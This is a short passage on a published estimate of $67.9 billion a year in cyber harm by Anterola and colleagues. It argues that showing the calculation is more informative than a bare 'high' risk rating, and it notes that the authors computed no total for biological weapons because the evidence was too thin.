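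The cyber estimate of $67.9 billion a year looks far more precise than its inputs allow. But because Anterola and colleagues published the calculation, readers can see that most of the total comes from common attacks and that nobody has measured the exposure factor. A developer who reported only a "high" risk would have revealed neither fact. The researchers did not calculate a total for biological weapons, because they found too little evidence to support one.
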